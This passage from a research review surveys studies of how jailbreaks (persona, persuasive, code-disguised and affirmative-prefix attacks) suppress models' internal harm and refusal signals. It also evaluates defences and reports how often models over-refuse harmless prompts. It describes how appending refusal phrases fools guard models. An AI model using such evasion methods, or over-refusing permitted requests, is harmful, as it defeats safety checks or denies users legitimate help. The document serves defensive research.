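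With jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on prompts that had jailbroken the model. On Qwen2, it flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a guard model. Persuasive wording had apparently not hidden the harm in most of these requests, even though the model answered them. However, all of the prompts were harmful, so the result doesn't rule out that the detector responds partly to persuasive style. Running it on harmless persuasive requests would test that.

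Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also changed the harm signal little. The signal may predate safety training. According to *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, directions taken late in pretraining have a modest effect on the finished assistant, though directions taken after post-training steer it much more effectively. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that OLMo-3's representation of moral content settles before refusal develops.

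### Which signal a jailbreak suppresses

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals on three types of successful jailbreaks. Like Zhao and colleagues, they took the harm signal from the end of the request and the refusal signal from the tokens after it. They also measured both signals while the model wrote its answer. The table gives the results for a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar patterns.

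| Jailbreak type | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Request rewritten by another model | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weak |

In the persona prompts, the harm signal was still present, but the surface form seems to have prevented it from leading to a refusal, so these refusals depended on the form of the prompt as well as on harm. In the code prompts, the harm signal was missing although the harmful content remained, so the model's representation of harm must depend on surface form too. A defence that only strengthened the link between the harm signal and refusal would therefore do little against the code prompts.

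The rewritten requests are harder to explain because they succeeded despite having a refusal signal. That signal, measured at one layer, therefore can't fully determine what the model does. Rewriting can also make a request milder, and a lower harm signal would then partly reflect a real reduction in harm.

Both signals returned strongly while the model answered persona and rewritten prompts, but it didn't stop. By then the answer contained harmful text, so the late harm signal doesn't show that the model had recognized the harm in the original request.

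HARC is also the name of the training method that Chua and colleagues built on these findings. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. For a harmful prompt, training minimizes

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a chosen margin. If $m$ is 0.5 and a prompt has a harm signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training can lower it only by raising the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, a similar formula pushes both signals down. The method applies the same losses while the model writes its answer. Other terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its responses to harmless requests close to the original ones.

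The table compares Llama 3.1 8B before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and after HARC.

| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten by another model, attack success | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasive rewrites, attack success | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fictional scenes, attack success | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Requests disguised as code, attack success | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
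| XSTest, over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

After HARC training, persona prompts and rewritten requests activated both directions, as plain harmful requests do. Code prompts still produced activations like those for harmless requests, and their success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that the method can only strengthen a signal the model already has.

HARC stopped most of the other attacks without the extra over-refusal that ordinary fine-tuning caused. That advantage may not come from linking harm to refusal, because HARC also had a term that protects responses to harmless requests, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't. Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC. Someone with access to the weights could undo it with about 160 harmful examples.

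### Alarming vocabulary in the signals

Two directions can look separate because of the prompts researchers used to find them. An earlier version of Kwon's study used XSTest and found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction. Kwon took this to mean that refusal responds to a feature separate from harm.

Kwon withdrew the claim after running the two-by-two test of harm and alarming vocabulary. The model had refused many of XSTest's harmless prompts, so its "refusal direction" partly reflected their alarming words. These mistaken refusals caused the low similarity.

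Zhao and colleagues also report a similarity of only about 0.1 for Llama 2, and mistaken refusals could have lowered it in the same way. Their inverted-question test doesn't depend on that figure, so it is still the better evidence that harm and refusal are distinct.

Kwon's two-by-two test also included a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which scored each prompt for harm from 0 to 1. Harmful prompts averaged 0.98 with or without alarming words, while harmless prompts with alarming words averaged 0.23. The model still refused more than half of these harmless prompts. Alarming words can therefore cause a refusal without raising the harm signal much, which may also be why Zhao and colleagues found wrongly refused requests among the harmless ones.

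Other harm probes respond much more to wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets. They then replaced the harmful part of each harmful prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labeled only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When they reworded these prompts to remove that structure, accuracy rose to 83–100% on the two datasets they report. The probes also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 12% for Kwon's.

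These failures don't show that the models lack a signal of harm, because a probe could do well in training without detecting harm. The harmful and harmless datasets differ so much in form that a classifier using only word counts usually exceeded 95% accuracy. The failures do make other studies' harm signals harder to interpret. Chua and colleagues, for example, took harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from a collection of ordinary chats, so a request disguised as code might have a low harm signal because it no longer resembles an AdvBench prompt.

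In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball and colleagues reduced this problem by having ChatGPT turn each harmful request into a harmless one with most of the same words and structure. Effective jailbreaks still lowered the harm signal along the resulting direction in most of their models. This is better evidence that some disguises hide harm from the model, although the rewriting may have replaced the most alarming words.

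### Predicting which jailbreaks will succeed

If all jailbreaks worked by the same internal mechanism, a probe that predicts the success of some types should also work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained such probes on 10,800 attempts with 35 types of attack. On familiar types, the probes predicted success with at least 70% accuracy on all five models and more than 80% on three. When the researchers left one attack type out of training and tested on it, accuracy was often below the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was a Ministral model with little safety training.

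Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts. Some of the probes' failures on unfamiliar attack types may have a simpler explanation. Success rates varied greatly between attack types, so a probe could do well on familiar types by learning which ones usually work, but this wouldn't help it with a new type.

Ball and colleagues found more in common between types of jailbreak. Subtracting the average change in activations caused by one type also weakened other types, while subtracting a random vector had much less effect. In the models most vulnerable to jailbreaks, the changes for different types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Removing the harm direction from these changes hardly reduced their similarity, so a weaker representation of harm explains only part of it.

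The two results are compatible. Joad and colleagues showed that many different directions can induce refusal, so a correction based on one jailbreak may stop another by pushing the model towards refusal, even if the two jailbreaks work in different ways.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score for how harmful a request is also predicts whether a jailbreak succeeds. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, both plain and inside jailbreak wrappers. The wrappers raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 27%. The score's area under the ROC curve for telling harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, so it still detected harm fairly well. But successful jailbreaks usually had lower harm scores than failed ones, and the area under the curve for telling them apart was 0.220, far below chance.

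Luo and colleagues present this as a warning against using harm scores to predict success. We would also expect it if refusals respond to harm, since the model represented the successful jailbreaks as less harmful. The same pattern could arise if milder requests get lower scores and are answered more often. The plain requests do show this pattern, with a value of 0.128. However, the relation remained after they accounted for each request's plain score, the model's response to the plain version and the type of wrapper.

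They also trained a probe directly on jailbreak success, and it did better than Kirch and colleagues' probes, with an area under the curve of 0.875 on wrapper types left out of training and 0.725 on WildJailbreak prompts. The wrappers were all templates applied to the same set of requests, so this doesn't show that such probes work across very different kinds of attack.

### Whether the harm signal causes refusals

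A signal that researchers can read may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Kwon tested this with an attack that starts the model's answer with a short affirmative phrase and lets the model continue. The prompt doesn't change, so the harm signal that the model computes from it doesn't change either. Refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100% to 3%. The prompts it answered had an average harm score of 0.975, so a strong harm signal is not enough to produce a refusal.

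The signal still seems to matter when the attack is weaker. With a less committal opening phrase, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29. The harm score predicted which prompts it would refuse, with an area under the curve of 0.63 to 0.72. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance, at 0.50 to 0.54. These results suggest that the model refuses because of harm rather than vocabulary, but the sample is small and the prompts may also have differed in subject and severity.

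Kwon then searched these 70 prompts for a direction that separated refusals from answers when every request was harmful. The best single direction reached only 0.73, and steering along a direction built from the same split restored no refusals under the full attack. A probe that used the whole activation reached about 0.85. The decision to refuse or answer can therefore be read from this model's activations, but it seems to be spread over many dimensions. In SmolLM2, which refuses less often, the decision was instead close to a single direction.

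Changing the signal is a stronger test than reading it, but it needs controls. When Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the attacked answer with an average from harmful prompts, refusals returned to 100%. An average from harmless prompts also returned refusals to 100%, so the replacement had merely disrupted the attack.

Adding only the harm direction during the answer restored refusals on 48% of harmful prompts, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. The harm signal therefore contributes to refusal in this model, but part of the effect comes from simply disturbing the activations. Kwon also computed the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied under attack. Adding that difference early in the answer restored 74% of refusals on new prompts, while a random vector of the same size restored none. The harm signal is therefore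 only part of what puts the model into a refusing state.

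## Detecting odd prompts compared with training on harmful content

A defence against transferred jailbreak prompts can respond to their unusual form or to the harm they ask for. Detecting unusual form doesn't require understanding the request, so it can work even when a disguise hides the harm from the model. But it misses harmful requests in ordinary language and may block harmless ones that look strange. Detecting harmful content should avoid both errors, although some detectors built for this purpose also respond to form. Because a system that refuses everything never misses an attack, any defence needs to be tested for refused harmless requests as well as missed attacks.

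### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model found each token, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold.

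Such a filter suits the near-nonsense strings that automated searches produce, because almost every token in them is a surprise. Suppose a plain harmful request has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 30, and a search adds another 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. Since the two parts are equally long, the perplexity of the whole prompt is

$$\sqrt{30 \times 10{,}000} \approx 548$$

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* tested a filter with a threshold of 175.6. The filter would block this prompt but let the plain request through, leaving the model to refuse it.

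A perplexity filter misses fluent jailbreak prompts because their text is not improbable. A role-play or a persuasive argument can have perplexity as low as any other well-written prompt, and some automated searches are designed to favour readable text. This seriously limits how well the filter can stop transferred prompts. Machine-found strings seldom transferred to the well-defended models that Meade and colleagues tested, while persona prompts were among the most transferable in the study by Angell and colleagues. The filter therefore works best against a type of prompt that often fails on well-defended models anyway.

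The filter also blocks many harmless prompts. In the draft-model study, it accepted 88% of ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge prompts, while the guard model Llama Guard 2 accepted 98%. In some cases, however, the filter missed fewer attacks than the other defences.

### When attacks are rare

Even a much better filter would raise mostly false alarms if few prompts were attacks. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of ordinary prompts, and one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 prompts there are 100 attacks, of which the filter flags 95, and 99,900 ordinary prompts, of which it flags 1,998. The share of alarms that are correct is

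$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.5\%$$

The filter classifies 98% of all prompts correctly, but more than 95% of the prompts it flags are harmless. For half of the prompts it flags to be attacks, it would have to flag only about 0.1% of harmless prompts. If it flagged 12% of harmless prompts, as the perplexity filter did, fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts would be attacks, even if it caught every attack.

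The same calculation applies to filters that look for harmful content. How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it refuses the prompt, nearly all the people refused have done nothing wrong. If it runs a slower and more accurate check, a 2% false-alarm rate may be acceptable.

### Checking whether a request survives rewriting

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks a prompt's structure without relying on the text being improbable. A language model sorts the prompt into labeled parts, another step reconstructs the request from those parts alone, and a final step compares the reconstruction with the original. A straightforward request should match its reconstruction. If a prompt hides a harmful request by scattering it through code, the reconstruction is likely to lose some of it, and the method flags the mismatch.

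The system also has a content check, in which a language model judges directly whether the original prompt is unsafe. The system blocks a prompt if either check flags it. On Qwen2.5-72B, the average attack success rate over nine sets of prompts fell from 23.7% to 3.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 1.9%. The table shows what each check contributed.

| Defence | Role-play prompts, attack success | Prompts rewritten by another model, attack success | Code and cipher prompts, attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
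|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Structural check only | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Content check only | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The structural check did almost nothing against role-play, which hides no part of the request. Over all nine sets, the content check alone allowed fewer successful attacks than the structural check (6.0% compared with 10.8%) and refused slightly fewer harmless prompts. But the structural check was far better on code. The most successful code format had an attack success rate of 96.9% without a defence and 0.2% with both checks. HARC, the training method based on internal harm signals, was also least effective against code prompts, so a structural check may be most useful when a model fails to recognise harm.

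The role-play result for the full system looks too good. The system blocks a prompt whenever either check does, so it should lower the success rate by at most the sum of the two checks' separate reductions, which is 10.7 percentage points. It lowered the rate by 17.9 points. The extra 7 points or so probably come from variation between runs or in the judge's labels.

About half of the harmless prompts had suspicious-looking wording, and the full system refused only 1.6% of those. This is good evidence that it doesn't simply react to alarming vocabulary. However, neither harmless set was designed to test harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers, where a structural check seems most likely to make mistakes.

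The attacks in the table used fixed prompts. When Yin and colleagues let three automated attackers revise their prompts against the full system, success rates were 4%, 10% and 22%. The false-alarm rate depends on the model that runs the checks. With Llama 3.1 70B in place of Qwen, the system refused 4.6% of harmless prompts.

Yin and colleagues report much worse over-refusal for some competing defences, but those comparisons are doubtful. In their tests, Llama Guard 2 caused 71% of the ordinary instructions in the AlpacaEval collection to be refused. In the draft-model study, the same guard model accepted 98% of ordinary prompts, some of them from AlpacaEval. A gap that large more likely comes from how the two teams ran the guard than from differences in the prompts.

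### Detectors that learned form instead of content

A probe on a model's activations could detect harmful content with little extra compute, since the model produces those activations anyway. But the probes that Wang and colleagues trained had learned typical phrasing and trigger words instead. Their accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points on cleaned prompts, which kept the structure of harmful requests but asked for something harmless.

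Wang and colleagues trained the same probes on harmful prompts from one dataset and also tested them on plain harmful prompts from two others. The probes caught 0–43% of these, depending on the model and the training data, and flagged 5–21% of ordinary instructions from an unfamiliar source. Using activations from a different layer or a more complex classifier did not solve the problem.

Asking the model directly whether a prompt was harmful worked much better, with 96.5–100% accuracy for three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. The result can't fully support this conclusion because it comes from the original datasets, where classifiers based on word counts also did well. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would better test whether they recognize harm or just alarming words.

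Guard models can learn a different shortcut. Many of them check responses as well as prompts, and Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that they can classify a response as safe because it contains a refusal phrase. In one of the main training datasets for guard models, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "harmless". In another, only 114 of 19,750 had the label "harmful". A guard model trained on such data can label almost all of these responses correctly without using anything beyond the refusal.

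To test for the shortcut, Feng and colleagues added short refusal phrases to harmful responses and left everything else unchanged. Without these phrases, WildGuard, which was trained on the first dataset, caught 67% of the harmful responses. At least one of three phrases changed its verdict to harmless for 38% of all the harmful responses, leaving about 30% that it caught whichever phrase was added. Unrelated sentences changed the verdict for less than 1%. Two guard models trained on a wider variety of safe responses were barely more sensitive to refusal phrases than to other sentences.

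This also affects measurements of transfer, because many studies use guard models as judges. In the same test, a refusal phrase could make WildGuard relabel about half of the harmful responses as refusals. A judge could therefore count a jailbreak as failed when the response contains a nominal refusal followed by harmful content.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by finding and suppressing a few internal components associated with the shortcut. Across seven guard models, the average share of harmful responses that a phrase could disguise fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards performed about as well as before on unaltered responses and on recognizing real refusals, so the fix did not seem to work by making them flag everything.

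### Refusals that explain the harm

Other methods change the safety training so that a model's refusals depend more on content. *Refuse without Refusal* divides refusals into a stock statement that the model can't help and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. The researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests contained the statement, the explanation or both.

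Leaving out the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on both parts, and 71% after training on explanations alone. Its average compliance on four jailbreak benchmarks hardly changed, going from 21% to 20%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. It went from answering 49% of the harmless prompts to answering 75%, and its compliance with jailbreaks went from 16% to 15%. On one set of plain harmful requests, compliance rose slightly, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral.

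Llama answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the explanations named the specific action and its danger, compared with 66% when they only mentioned "such a request" or something similar. It also complied with more of the plain harmful requests, 4–5% compared with 2–3%. The jailbreak results above come from the original mixture of explanations, so they don't establish that the more specific version is equally resistant.

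The stock refusal statement seems to do harm largely because it is always the same. When the researchers put the same polite, neutral opening before every explanation, the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% it answered with the refusal statement. Using 15 different refusal statements raised that 39% to 55%. A fixed opening may let the model learn a simple association between risky-looking words and the first few tokens of a refusal. An explanation of the harm depends more on the rest of the request, so training on explanations makes the model more likely to use it.

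The researchers also examined which words in 79 harmless prompts most affected the start of the model's answer. After training on explanations alone, these words were relevant to the meaning of the request in 78 prompts. After training on both parts, they were relevant in seven prompts and risky-sounding in 48. This is fairly direct evidence that changing the wording of refusals can change what the model responds to, though it depends on the researchers' own classification of the words.

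### Matching harmless examples to harmful ones

Xue and colleagues kept the refusals in the training data but replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca with 248 harmless fragments of harmful training requests, and trained the model to answer the fragments. These share most of their wording with the harmful requests, so the model has to use the harmful part to tell them apart.

The table compares the two kinds of harmless examples. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen because strong models tend to refuse them. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse. The requests were plain except in the last row, where an attack started the model's answer with an affirmative phrase.

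| Model and training method | Over-refusal, ordinary examples | Over-refusal, matched examples | Harmful requests, ordinary examples | Harmful requests, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 99.9% | 59.2% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 57.1% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning | 99.9% | 55.3% | 18.2% | 25.1% |

Matched examples lowered over-refusal by about 40 points in every case, but the models also refused fewer harmful requests. They still refused more than half of the difficult harmless prompts, whereas Llama 3 had refused 17% and Llama 2 had refused 5% before this safety training.

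The trade-off also appeared when Xue and colleagues made the harmless examples less similar to the harmful ones. The model then refused 55–60% of everyday user queries, up from 21%, and failed to refuse about 4% of harmful requests, down from 8%. If training on the most similar examples had taught the model to recognize harm perfectly, it could have reduced both errors. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, so some of the extra answers to harmful requests after that training may contain nothing harmful.

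### Training on trick questions

A model might also learn to look past misleading appearances by training on questions that have nothing to do with safety. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 72,000 examples based on trick questions from a Chinese internet forum. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking seems sensible for such a short distance, but the car has to be there to be washed.

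They trained three reasoning models on these questions. A frozen copy of each model was given an explanation of the trick and guided the version in training, which was given only the question. This version and the original model then received the same safety training on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones. None of the safety examples was a jailbreak prompt. The table gives the results for WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and XSTest's harmless ones.

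| Model | Attack success, safety training only | Attack success, trick questions first | Over-refusal, safety training only | Over-refusal, trick questions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 53% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 41% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

Attack success fell on all three jailbreak benchmarks for all three models, by 12 points on average. Over-refusal rose by two to five prompts out of XSTest's 250. When the researchers combined the trick questions with a stronger safety-training method, average attack success fell from 17.4% to 15.1% and over-refusal fell from 4.2% to 3.1%. The drop in both errors is encouraging, but the researchers trained each version only once, and two of the nine attack results got worse.

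The cause of the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trick questions from that of the extra training method, and almost 1% of the questions were about safety. In their written reasoning, models trained on trick questions were no better at working out what a disguised prompt asked for, but they were about 15 points more likely to start following a safety rule before any harmful planning. The training may therefore have helped the models act on what they understood more than it helped them see through the disguise.

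### Using transfer as a warning sign

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* describes a safeguard in which a small model first writes 20 draft answers to each prompt, and Llama Guard 2 then checks the prompt together with each draft. If Llama Guard 2 classifies more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe, which means at least four, the system refuses the prompt. The safeguard can therefore stop an attack that transfers to the small model only some of the time.

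The safeguard reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 applied to the prompt alone, though this figure could be relative or in percentage points. The reduction was 57% for machine-found strings but only about 8% for more readable prompts from another automated search, which had also transferred less often to the small models. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 98%, but the test included no harmless prompts that were alarming or oddly structured. A small model might easily write something violent in answer to a harmless question about a crime novel, for example.

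A guard model can instead wait for the large model's real answer, but this took from several seconds to more than five minutes per attack, compared with 0.4–1.4 seconds for the drafts. The safeguard also missed 17% fewer attacks on average than this slower check, but the results varied so much that it must have missed more than the slower check in some combinations of attack and model.

One of the two small models, OPT-125M, is a base model with no safety training, so a harmful draft from it isn't evidence that two models share a weakness in their refusals. The draft may instead make the request's purpose clear to the guard model. In that case, the safeguard detects harmful content, and it should work poorly on ciphers and other disguises that a small model can't read.

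Defences can transfer between models too. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 79 models by the similarity of their responses. Their defence puts one example of a refused attack before every prompt, and they chose the most effective example separately for each of 23 models. An example chosen for one model worked better on models with similar responses (a rank correlation of −0.68 between the distance between models and the reduction in attack success). Using an example from a similar model was only slightly better than using one from another model by the same company. They selected the examples by attack success alone, so they could have favoured ones that also make a model refuse harmless requests.
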